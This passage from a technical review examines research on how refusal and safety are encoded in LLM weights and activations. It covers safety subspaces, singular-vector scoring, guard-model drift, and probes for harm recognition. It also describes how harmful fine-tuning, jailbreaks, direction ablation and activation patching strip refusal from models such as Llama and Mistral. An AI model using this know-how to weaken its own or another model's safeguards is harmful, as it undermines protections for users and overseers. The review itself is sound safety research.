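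The table adds a third spectrum, in which ten directions share most of the energy, and also gives the results for a threshold of 0.9.

| Shares of the 31 directions | Entropy rule, 0.5 | Energy rule, 0.5 | Entropy rule, 0.9 | Energy rule, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.97, thirty of 0.001 | 14 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Ten of 0.0958, twenty-one of 0.002 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| All equal | 16 | 16 | 28 | 28 |

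When ten directions share the energy, the two rules nearly agree, but when a single direction dominates, the entropy rule badly understates the concentration. At 0.9, the threshold that Zhou and colleagues used for the layer 15 comparison, the entropy rule does not distinguish the most concentrated spectrum in the table from a flat one. It would also rank the matrix with one dominant direction as less dense than the matrix with ten. The total entropy is 0.237 for the most concentrated spectrum and 3.43 for the flat one, but the rule divides by the total, which removes this difference.

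How much this affects the results for Llama-3.1-8B depends on its singular values. Zhou and colleagues plot the retained rank against η but do not report those values. There is some reason to expect a dominant direction, because their normalisation centres each column but does not subtract the average output across inputs. If a matrix produces much the same output for every token of every refusal, that common part will form a large first direction. Wei and colleagues found their directions from similar outputs in the Llama-2 models, without the normalisation, and removing the top one destroyed most of the 7B model's accuracy. If Llama-3.1-8B also has such directions, safety information that appears widely spread in some matrices may be highly concentrated.

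### Does the spectrum describe safety?

Zhou and colleagues compute their measure only from harmful queries and their refusals, with no harmless queries for comparison. Their spectrum therefore shows how many directions a matrix uses while the model refuses, whether or not those directions relate to safety. Suppose a matrix writes (10, 1) during refusals and (10, 0) during ordinary answers. Only the second coordinate distinguishes a refusal from an ordinary answer, and it holds about 1% of the energy in the refusal output. A measure based only on refusals would describe this matrix almost entirely by the first coordinate, which has nothing to do with safety.

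Zhou and colleagues' proof that the main directions of a matrix's refusal output are also those of the safety vector relies on a doubtful assumption. They write the aligned weights as the sum of the unaligned weights, a safety-related change and a change that harms general ability, and assume that the safety-related change produces the largest variations in the output. But the unaligned weights also contribute to the output, and their contribution is likely to be much larger. In behavioural tests, adding the projected part of a safety vector to fine-tuned models restored refusal with little harm to other tasks, which suggests that the subspace contains most of what is needed for refusal. An estimate of density would also require evidence that the subspace contains little else, which these tests don't provide.

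The calibration texts may also be unusually repetitive. Aligned models tend to refuse in a few stock sentences, and if the recorded inputs include these sentences, the matrices that help produce them will give similar outputs each time. That alone would make their spectra look concentrated. It might explain why o_proj, which writes to the residual stream, is densest in deep layers, where the model is close to producing its next word. Repeating the measurement with harmless requests that all receive the same kind of short stock reply could test this. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of queries from 16 to 512, and from 32 upwards the repaired model refused at least 99% of harmful requests on all three test sets. They do not report whether the retained ranks were equally stable.

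The difference between q_proj and v_proj also appears on ordinary text. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) used Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 to measure the effective rank of the attention matrices in LLaMA-7B, which is roughly how many singular values it takes to represent each matrix well. Value matrices had a much higher effective rank than query and key matrices, often above 1,000. This is not a direct replication of the layer 15 result, because the model and the measure are different, but it found a difference in the same direction without using harmful prompts. Perhaps v_proj needs more directions than q_proj for nearly any text, because it extracts the content that attention moves, while q_proj only helps decide where the content comes from.

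A further problem is that the matrices differ in shape and therefore in maximum rank. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers' report, lists 32 attention heads for the 8B model but only 8 key/value heads, because each group of four query heads shares one key head and one value head. *AQUA* (2025), a paper on more efficient attention, gives the same numbers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 128 dimensions per head. So q_proj has 32 × 128 = 4,096 outputs and v_proj has 8 × 128 = 1,024, and neither matrix's rank can exceed its number of outputs.

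If Zhou and colleagues divide the retained rank by the largest rank the matrix could have, the smaller matrix will tend to have the larger proportion. For example, if q_proj and v_proj both need 450 directions, q_proj retains 11% of its rank and v_proj retains 44%, a gap of 33 percentage points. A gap of just over 30 points in layer 15 is therefore compatible with equal density, if density means how few directions a matrix needs. The result that q_proj is densest in shallow layers and o_proj in deep ones is less affected, because both matrices have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, but it still lacks a harmless comparison.

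### Scoring each direction for both safety and utility

Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, include the comparison that LSSF leaves out. They record each matrix's outputs on refusals of AdvBench prompts and, separately, on ordinary answers from Alpaca. From each set of outputs they take the 128 main directions, which gives a safety projection P_s and a utility projection P_u. They then decompose the weight matrix itself, and give each of its output directions u_i the score

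score_i = u_iᵀP_s u_i − u_iᵀP_u u_i

The first term is the squared length of the part of u_i in the safety subspace. It is 1 if u_i lies entirely in that subspace and 0 if u_i is at right angles to it. The second term is the same quantity for the utility subspace. Suppose a matrix has three output directions, a, b and c. If the safety subspace contains a and b and the utility subspace contains a and c, then a scores 0, b scores 1 and c scores −1. Direction b is the safety-critical one. A measure based on refusals alone would score a and b equally, but here a scores 0 because ordinary answers also depend on it.

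The scores in this example add up to zero, as they do for any matrix with no more outputs than inputs. Both subspaces have 128 dimensions, so the safety terms in such a matrix sum to 128, and so do the utility terms. Some directions must then score above zero unless every direction scores exactly zero. The same would happen if the scores compared two harmless sets of text. Safety-critical directions therefore appear in every layer partly because of how Gu and colleagues define them, and their presence cannot by itself show that every layer has a safety component.

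Gu and colleagues tested the scores by using the directions in safety training. They trained adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to the fixed original weights, and started each adapter from 128 chosen directions. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ReFAT, which trains the model to refuse while its internal signs of harm are suppressed. The attack success rate is the average over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The utility score averages tests of conversation, instruction-following, mathematics and willingness to answer harmless XSTest questions.

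| Starting point of the adapter | Attack success rate (%) | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 12.3 | 80.51 |
| Random directions of the matrix | 10.6 | 80.93 |
| Highest safety term | 10.6 | 81.29 |
| Largest singular values | 10.5 | 81.36 |
| Highest safety term minus utility term | 9.7 | 82.18 |

Subtracting the utility term gave the best result on both measures, but random directions already achieved about two thirds of the reduction in attacks. Much of the safety gain therefore seems to come from the form of the adapter rather than the choice of directions. The choice matters more for utility, where random directions achieved only a quarter of the gain. The remaining differences are about one point, which is small for a test with 200 harmful instructions. Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison with CAT, another training method, but the attack rates for random directions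 and for those with the largest singular values are identical in all seven columns. This looks like a copying error, so the safety figures from that comparison are hard to trust.

Gu and colleagues also use the scores to estimate how widely each matrix spreads its safety-critical directions. They add up the positive scores in a matrix and count how many of the top directions it takes to reach 10% of the sum. MLP matrices needed considerably more directions than attention matrices, and early layers needed more than middle and late ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that safety-critical information is denser in the MLPs because it occupies more directions there. Zhou and colleagues use "density" in the opposite sense, for information packed into fewer directions. In that sense, Gu and colleagues found the MLPs less dense than attention matrices, which agrees with LSSF's finding that the densest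 matrices are q_proj and o_proj, both in attention.

This count depends on how evenly the positive scores are distributed, not on their size, so doubling every score in a matrix would leave it unchanged. Gu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that safety and utility overlap less in the MLPs, but the two results concern different properties. The overlap could be smaller in the MLPs whether the safety-critical part occupies five directions or five hundred.

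Allowing the number of directions to vary between matrices seems to help. Setting the counts by the 10% rule shrank the ReFAT adapters from 640 to 190 megabytes, and their average attack success rate was 10.1%, close to the full-size version's 9.7%. Adapters of roughly similar total size with 32 directions in every matrix averaged 13.7%. More than half of that gap comes from one attack method, GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt. Even so, this is the most practical evidence that matrices differ in how many directions safety training needs.

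The directions ranked as most "safety-critical" depend partly on the prompts used to find them. When Gu and colleagues added a second set of harmful requests, SorryBench, to the AdvBench prompts, 97% of the directions with positive scores stayed the same, but only 60% of the top ones did. The true dependence may be stronger, since the new set still included the old prompts. Adapters that started from the new top directions performed about as well as before, with an average attack success rate of 9.9%. So a matrix appears to have many directions that work about equally well for safety training.

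## The view that safety cannot be separated from general ability in the weights

Wei and colleagues and Gu and colleagues found safety-critical directions by subtracting those that ordinary answers also use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, make the strongest case that no separate safety directions exist. They argue that the directions in weight space that change safety most also change everything else most. Their evidence comes from Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5.

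If this view is right, it is a problem for a popular kind of defence that protects refusal during fine-tuning by filtering out weight changes along supposed safety directions. Such a filter helps only if those directions matter more for safety than for the new task.

### Building a candidate subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues subtract a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and decompose each matrix of differences into singular values. The k strongest output directions form the candidate safety subspace, with a projection matrix P. (LSSF uses the same kind of matrix, but takes its directions from the model's outputs during refusals.) They then fine-tune the aligned model on new data and split the resulting change D into two parts:

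D = P D + (I − P) D

Adding only P D to the aligned model keeps the part of the fine-tuning that lies in the candidate subspace, while adding only (I − P) D keeps the rest. For example, if the candidate subspace is the single direction (1, 1), a change D with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) splits into a part inside the subspace, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and a part outside it, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each part has half of D's energy.

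As controls, they repeat everything with k singular directions picked at random from the same difference, and with k directions from a random matrix.

### Keeping only the strongest directions

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o-mini score the models' replies to AdvBench prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

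The subspace contained no more of the harmful change than of the mathematical one, which suggests that it is not specific to safety. For both kinds of fine-tuning, the share of energy inside the subspace grew in proportion to k, and random directions held just as much. But for the same energy, the strongest alignment directions had larger effects than random ones, raising both mathematics accuracy and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to changes along these directions, whatever the training data.

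The next table shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remains when only a quarter of the directions are kept, calculated from their scores. "Random" is the control that picks directions from the same difference.

| Model | Mathematics, strongest | Mathematics, random | Harm, strongest | Harm, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
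| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the two smallest models, the strongest directions help both kinds of fine-tuning by broadly similar margins, as they should if safety cannot be separated from general ability. In the other three, they help harmful fine-tuning more, which would suggest some specialisation. Neither pattern is reliable. Fine-tuning raised the 7B Qwen model's accuracy only from 0.74 to 0.81, so an error of 0.01 shifts its mathematics figures by 14 percentage points. For Llama-2 7B, six of the harmfulness scores for random directions are identical to those in a later experiment with different training data, which looks like a copying error.

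The candidate subspaces are also large. A quarter of the directions in a matrix with 4,096 outputs is 1,024, whereas Wei and colleagues' safety-critical part had fewer than 100 directions. A component that small could lie within the larger subspace without affecting the averages much. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested 1% of the directions, but that keeps so little of the fine-tuning that neither score changes much.

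Because the alignment difference also includes instruction training, Ponkshe and colleagues built a second candidate by training base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. This is the right idea, but the training did not make the models very safe. Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's chat version scored 1.74. Repeating the experiment on Llama-3.2 1B with direct preference optimisation gave the same overall pattern.

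### Filtering out harm

Next, Ponkshe and colleagues replaced 20% of the mathematics data with harmful examples and tried to remove the harm by keeping only (I − P) D. Harmfulness fell as they removed more directions, but so did mathematics accuracy. Removing the strongest alignment directions cost more accuracy than removing random ones, with no extra reduction in harm. (The exact trade-off is hard to check, because the table for this experiment appears to give scores for keeping the directions rather than removing them.)

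They also applied both projections to one layer at a time in the 1.5B Qwen model. Neither projection separated harm from mathematics at any of the ten layers they tried. This is the paper's most relevant result for someone hoping to protect a few layers and change the rest, though it comes from one small model and leaves out about two thirds of its layers.

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 61–62% in the 1.5B model under every projection, and the model refused only 3–4% of harmless XSTest requests. So neither general damage nor over-refusal explains the changes in harmfulness. But the conclusion is also narrower, because the projections affected how much new mathematics the model learned, not the knowledge it already had. Ponkshe and colleagues show that one way of filtering a fine-tuning update fails, but not that removing refusal from a finished model must damage its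 other abilities.

Another filter seems to work better. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with up to 20% unsafe examples, the same proportion as in Ponkshe and colleagues' mixture. Harmfulness stayed close to its minimum, and the model kept its gains on the task. The method restricts how the update responds to harmful inputs. If D is the update to a weight matrix, x is the matrix's input for a harmful prompt, and D x = 0, then the update leaves the matrix's output for that prompt unchanged, even if it changes the output for other prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues' projections restrict the directions an update can write to, but not the inputs it responds to. Harmful and ordinary requests could differ as inputs even if the model writes along the same directions for both.

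*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also finds more structure than the no-separation view would suggest. Gradients from safety training occupy few directions, while those from mathematics and code spread over many. However, the safety and task gradients conflict, which means they are not at right angles, so a safety component can be compact and still not be separate from general ability.

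### Shared directions in weights and activations

A safety subspace might still exist outside the strongest alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weight changes from alignment, harmful fine-tuning and mathematics fine-tuning. For each change, they took the fewest output directions that hold a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are two such sets, of sizes k₁ and k₂, then

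overlap = (sum of squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two sets of 100 directions that share 10 and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.10. Random sets of that size would average about 0.024.

Every pair of weight changes overlapped more than chance. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that if alignment and harmful fine-tuning both act on a safety subspace, they should overlap most, since one creates refusal and the other destroys it. That pair did not overlap most in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, harmful and mathematics fine-tuning overlapped most. Both start from the same model and use the same training recipe, which favours overlap. But that cannot explain the result for the models trained only on safe answers, where safety training overlapped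 most with mathematics fine-tuning.

The measure could easily miss a small shared component, though. Suppose alignment and harmful fine-tuning each need 500 directions and share five that control refusal. Those five add only 0.01 to the overlap, and differences in how the two kinds of training affect grammar or formatting could change it by much more.

Ponkshe and colleagues made the same comparison for activations, with 5,000 prompts each from a mathematics set and two harmful sets. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics. They conclude from this and the weight results that safety is not linearly separable, but activations can span the same subspace and still be linearly separable. For example, if ordinary prompts give the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and harmful ones give (3, 2) and (2, 3), both pairs span the same plane, so the overlap is 1. But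 the coordinates sum to 1 for every ordinary prompt and 5 for every harmful one, so a threshold on the sum separates them. Wei and colleagues' accurate probes show that real activations can be separable in this way.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that single directions can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that such directions are specific to safety and remain so after fine-tuning. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this objection in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, where they test what else changes when they remove one such behaviour.

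Sharma and colleagues used five kinds of disallowed request, such as copyright violations and sexual content. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and once with an instruction to follow safety policy strictly. For each kind of request, they used the two main directions of difference between the resulting activations to define a subspace. They then projected this subspace out of the residual stream and measured the change in log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY), the model's preference for the label REFUSE over COMPLY.

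| Model | Change for the same kind of request | Average change for other kinds | Change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

A change of 4.06 in the log-odds of refusal multiplies or divides the odds by about 58, and a change of 3.71 does so by about 41. So an intervention aimed at one kind of request affects the others nearly as much. The spillover is also uneven. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected sexual content, but removing the subspace for sexual content had little effect on deceptive requests.

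However, all five kinds involve refusal, and Sharma and colleagues intervened with subspaces that still contained the common refuse-or-comply signal. The table therefore shows that a model uses shared directions to refuse requests on different topics. Ponkshe and colleagues make the stronger claim that refusal also shares these directions with arithmetic or grammar, but the table doesn't show this.

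### What safety density would then measure

If Ponkshe and colleagues are right that the most influential directions serve every task, a density score calculated from refusals would mostly describe how a matrix behaves on any text. A layer that writes along a few strong directions would look dense whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. Protecting the densest layers during editing would therefore protect parts of the model that every task uses, and might prevent the model from learning the new task.

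Attempts to find the same safety weights with different datasets provide some evidence for this view. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied four published methods to ten safety datasets each and checked whether each method selected the same weights for every dataset. They divided the number of weights selected for all ten datasets by the number selected for at least one, a ratio that would be 1 if the selections were identical. For the two scores that Wei and colleagues use, the ratio ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, and it fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 after they removed weights that also mattered for harmless questions. For a method that selects whole rows or columns of matrices, it fell from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19. The weights selected most consistently for safety therefore seem to be largely ones that also matter for ordinary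 answers.

Li, Su and colleagues suggest that a well-defined safety region may not exist, but dividing by the union of ten sets understates the overlap between them. If each dataset yields 100 weights, 80 common to all ten and 20 unique to it, the score is 80/280, or about 0.29. With that score, the share of each set common to all ten could be much lower than 80%, because the other weights may partly overlap, but it is at least 29%. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost nothing. Some weights seem to matter consistently for refusals, even after the subtraction, although many of the others vary between datasets. The method for finding bands of middle layers fared worse, as Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the published bands.

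### Is LSSF's safety subspace isolated?

Zhou and colleagues disagree with Ponkshe and colleagues, claiming that the safety subspace is isolated from general ability and stays stable during fine-tuning. Their proof of isolation is circular because they assume that the safety vector divides into a part that affects only safety and a part that affects only ability. They split the vector into a safety-related change, τ, and a change that suppresses general ability, τ̂, then say that τ̂ does not affect safety and so cannot be among the main directions of the model's output on refusals.

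The second step would fail even if the first were correct. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much they change the output, not by which behaviour they affect. If τ̂ moves the output by 3 units along a direction that suppresses ability, and τ moves it by 1 unit along another, the decomposition will rank the ability-suppressing direction first. The theorem that Zhou and colleagues cite guarantees only that keeping the largest singular values gives the closest approximation of a given rank.

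Their benchmark results are better evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak data to make it refuse more, and took the difference in weights as a safety vector. They then projected this vector onto their subspace and added the result to the original model. They did this twice, once with a vector from training all the weights and once with one from training an adapter. The first two rows show refusal rates, and the rest show percentage scores on general tests.

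| Test | Original model | All weights: after training | All weights: projected part added | Adapter: after training | Adapter: projected part added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoAnythingNow | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| AdvBench | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.14 | 69.14 | 69.17 | 67.28 | 69.18 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.79 | 80.97 | 84.52 | 82.56 | 83.78 |
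| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.65 | 35.01 | 81.88 | 45.79 | 82.42 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 68.29 | 20.03 | 68.52 | 31.42 | 68.20 |
| MBPP (programming) | 59.20 | 57.40 | 59.40 | 56.80 | 60.40 |

Safety training by itself badly damaged reasoning and instruction-following. Adding only the projected part gave the same refusal rates without that damage. This is good evidence that editing can raise refusal rates in Llama-3.1-8B with little harm to these five abilities, and evidence against the claim that safety gains always require a comparable loss of usefulness.

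The test does not show that the subspace is isolated, because it adds a small change inside the subspace, and the model may tolerate that change while still using the same directions for ordinary language. For example, when Wei and colleagues removed the top refusal direction from Llama2-7B-chat, general accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, so that direction was clearly not reserved for safety.

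The comparison also lacks two controls. Projection shrinks the safety vector, so adding the whole vector at reduced strength might also have preserved the general scores. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, would show whether the choice of directions matters. Zhou and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal.

Their evidence for stability is indirect. They calculate the subspace from the aligned model before fine-tuning, and it still works for repairs afterwards. For example, after fine-tuning on news classification, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4% of AdvBench requests. The repair raised this to 100%, while classification accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.85. But an outdated subspace could still produce a good repair, because the added component brings its own directions. A direct test would recalculate the subspace after fine-tuning and measure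 how far it had turned.

### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) track safety subspaces layer by layer through harmless fine-tuning. For each of three guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts for other systems, they trained adapters on 2,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The drift ratio in the table, measured at the final layer, is the average length of the activation change inside the safety subspace divided by the average length of the whole change.

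| Guard model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 0.77 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.65 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 0.51 |

Hossain and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning overwriting the directions most important to safety, especially in Granite Guardian, where they think a few directions hold most of the safety information. The refusal rates are weak evidence because they come from keyword matching on 20 prompts. LlamaGuard's apparent improvement is a change from one refusal to three. LlamaGuard normally replies "safe" or "unsafe" instead of refusing, which probably explains why keyword matching could not classify 90% of its original replies.

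Granite Guardian may simply have broken. After fine-tuning, none of its replies were recognisable as refusals or harmful answers. The distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts and the cosine similarity between its new and old activations were both 0.00. A numerical fault that made every vector zero or invalid would produce these results. If the vectors had become zero, the change in each activation would be the original vector with its sign reversed, and the ratio of 0.77 would describe the original model, not the effect of fine-tuning.

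The subspaces are also less specific to safety than their name suggests. Hossain and colleagues find the 32 directions for each layer by combining the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts with the variation within each group. Only the difference between the averages separates the groups by construction. Most of the other directions probably reflect topic, wording or length. A random set of 32 directions in WildGuard's 4,096-dimensional space would give a drift ratio of about 0.09, so the reported 0.65 is far above chance. But it may only mean that fine-tuning moves activations along the directions in which they already vary most, as we would expect from Ponkshe and colleagues' account.

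Across the three models, the drift was small halfway through the layers and largest in the last third. Changes from earlier layers accumulate in the residual stream, so this pattern does not mean that fine-tuning changed the weights of the last layers most.

WildGuard's result is the most informative. After fine-tuning, its score for how well harmful and harmless activations separate, relative to the spread within each group, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01. Yet the share of attacks that a second model judged successful also rose, from 9.2% to 17.1%. WildGuard's activations apparently still distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but the difference affected its responses less often, as Guo and colleagues' account of refusal would predict. Hossain and colleagues calculated each subspace once, from the original model, so they measured movement within a fixed subspace, not whether the subspace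 itself rotated. LSSF's claim of stability therefore remains untested in these models.

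## Why safety training might change some layers more than others

Developers rarely choose which layers safety training will change. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) points out that preference methods typically apply the training loss to all trainable layers, without accounting for how the changes are distributed among them. So if refusal comes to depend on some layers more than others, the cause is probably in the pretrained model, the training data or the architecture. There are four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

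One possible explanation is that early layers can't detect harm because they have not yet worked out what the sentence means. To identify "kill the process" as harmless, a model has to combine "kill" with its object, which requires attention and may take several layers. If so, harmful and harmless requests should be hard to tell apart in the first few layers of any model, and safety training should mostly change later layers.

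Another possible explanation is that the pretrained model already represents harmfulness, so safety training only has to connect this representation to refusal at some depth. This is close to Guo and colleagues' account of routing. If this is right, harmfulness should be about as easy to detect in a base model as in its aligned version, and training should change how later layers use that information.

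The amount and variety of safety data might also affect how many layers change. A few hundred similar refusals might require changes in only a few layers, while thousands of varied ones might require changes in many. If so, training the same base model on more varied refusals should spread the change across more layers.

Finally, matrix shapes and layer types may limit where a change can be stored. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, v_proj's maximum rank is a quarter of q_proj's. If such limits matter, models with the same architecture should show the same pattern of change even if their training data differs.

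### Can unaligned models recognise harm?

Li and colleagues infer that alignment creates the safety layers, because their similarity curves showed no gap in the three base models they tested.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They tested base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained two classifiers on the last-position vector to tell malicious questions from ordinary ones. One was a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin, and the other was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The malicious questions came from AdvBench and two similar test sets, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones. The researchers held back 30% of the questions for testing.

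Before the first layer, both classifiers did little better than guessing. Their accuracy approached 80% after one layer and exceeded 95% after a few more. Accuracy was about the same for base and aligned models, so Zhou, Yu and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining.

For the chat models, they also gave the classifiers the harder task of sorting prompts into ordinary questions, plain malicious questions and jailbreaks. Guessing would score about 33%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with layers counted from zero.

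| Model | Classifier | Before layer 0 | After layer 0 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Linear | 31.3 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Small network | 32.9 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Linear | 31.3 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Small network | 32.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
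| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Linear | 31.3 | 39.1 | 62.4 | 88.4 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Small network | 32.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

In Mistral, the small network could sort the prompts after layer 0, while the linear classifier, a support vector machine, could do so only three layers later. The early layers may encode the difference in a way that no flat boundary captures. But the delay could also arise because Zhou, Yu and colleagues used the support vector machine's default settings, which can fit poorly when activations are very small.

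### How both results can hold

The two results are compatible because cosine similarity compares whole vectors, whereas a classifier can learn to ignore everything except the one direction that matters. Suppose that each query's vector has three parts at right angles to one another:

- a part of length 10 that all queries share
- a part of length 5 for the query's own content, at right angles to the content of every other query
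- a "harm" coordinate, which is 0.5 for malicious queries and −0.5 for ordinary ones.

The squared length of every vector is 100 + 25 + 0.25 = 125.25. The dot product of two ordinary queries is 100.25, so the angle between them is 36.8 degrees. For an ordinary query and a malicious one, the dot product is 99.75 and the angle is 37.2 degrees. The 0.4-degree gap would be invisible on Li and colleagues' plots, but a classifier that uses the harm coordinate would never make a mistake.

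Now suppose safety training stretches the harm coordinate to 5 and −5. The angle between two ordinary queries becomes 33.6 degrees and the angle for a mixed pair becomes 60, so the gap grows to about 26 degrees. The distinction between malicious and ordinary queries now makes up much more of the vector, even though the model has gained no new information about which queries are malicious.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues' own plots show the same contrast. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together where possible. Like cosine similarity, it depends on whole vectors. In most of the chat models they plotted, malicious and ordinary questions separated clearly only after eight or nine layers, well after the classifiers had succeeded. In base models, t-SNE did not separate them well at all. So Li and colleagues have good evidence that alignment makes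 the distinction prominent, but not that base models lack it.

### What the early classifiers detect

It is less clear that the classifiers detect harm. In the main experiment, the malicious and ordinary questions came from different sources, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the source. Zhou, Yu and colleagues tested a similar case by training classifiers to tell harmless questions written by GPT-4 from harmless questions written by Claude. The topics were very similar, but average accuracy across layers was still 94–97%. Claude's questions were longer (13.9 tokens on average, compared with 9.8), which may explain the result. If classifiers can tell apart two sets of harmless questions this well, 95% accuracy on malicious questions is weak evidence that they detect an ethical concept.

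Zhou, Yu and colleagues argue that the classifiers can't be overfitting, because they fail before the first layer. But when every prompt ends with the same chat template, the last-position vectors are identical at that point, so no classifier could tell the prompts apart.

Other work also suggests that surface features are enough to tell kinds of prompts apart. *False Sense of Security* (2025) finds that classifiers for malicious prompts rely on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and that they do poorly once the experimenters control for these. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of reasoning questions from factual ones at layer 1, and suggests that differences in vocabulary and format between the source datasets may be responsible.

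Early layers may therefore not have assembled the meaning of a sentence yet, since a classifier can detect the word "bomb" without that meaning. A fairer test would use matched pairs of prompts, such as one about killing a process and one about killing a person, with the same format and similar vocabulary. If classifiers trained on other prompts could separate these pairs in the first few layers of a base model, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

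The same problem weakens the evidence that pretrained models already represent harmfulness, because equal accuracy in base and aligned models might only mean that both represent vocabulary.

### What alignment changes in the middle layers

Better evidence that training connects harm to refusal comes from what models do with the distinction later on. Zhou, Yu and colleagues took the stream at each middle layer and applied the matrix that normally converts the final stream into scores for the next token. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7b-chat, words such as "sorry" and "unable" appeared for malicious questions at around layers 16 to 24, and words such as "sure" and "glad" for ordinary ones. The base model instead tended to produce formatting words such as "answer" for both. (Zhou, Yu and colleagues call the words in the chat model "emotions", but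 they look more like early drafts of a refusal or an acceptance.)

They then tested whether this stage affects the reply. While the model processed a malicious question, they replaced its last-position vector at one middle layer with an average taken from five harmless questions, but only for the first token of the reply. The share of malicious questions that the model answered rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 0% to 1.7% in Llama-2-7b-chat. The replacement discards everything in the vector, not just the signal to refuse, so the test does not isolate the connection between harm and refusal. But it does show that a middle layer's state at the start of the reply can largely determine whether some models comply.

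*HARC* (2026) gives a reason to treat recognising harm and refusing as separate steps. It finds one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The similarity between these directions varies with depth, and in Llama it is lowest in late layers.

Training may do more than connect the two, though. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that models use to produce harmful answers once a jailbreak has defeated refusal. They multiplied each weight by its gradient to estimate how much less likely the harmful answer would be if the weight were zero. They then deleted the highest-scoring weights, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Deleting about 0.0005–0.001% of all weights greatly reduced harmful answers in aligned models and left most general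 abilities largely intact. However, the models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests.

The same procedure worked less well in base models, where reducing harmful answers did more damage to general ability. Across training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, the separation emerged gradually, especially after preference training. If safety training only connected an existing representation of harm to refusal, there would be no obvious reason for it to reorganise the weights that produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that additional training in general, rather than safety training, could be responsible. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training without explicit safety training, showed no such separation once they disabled refusal.

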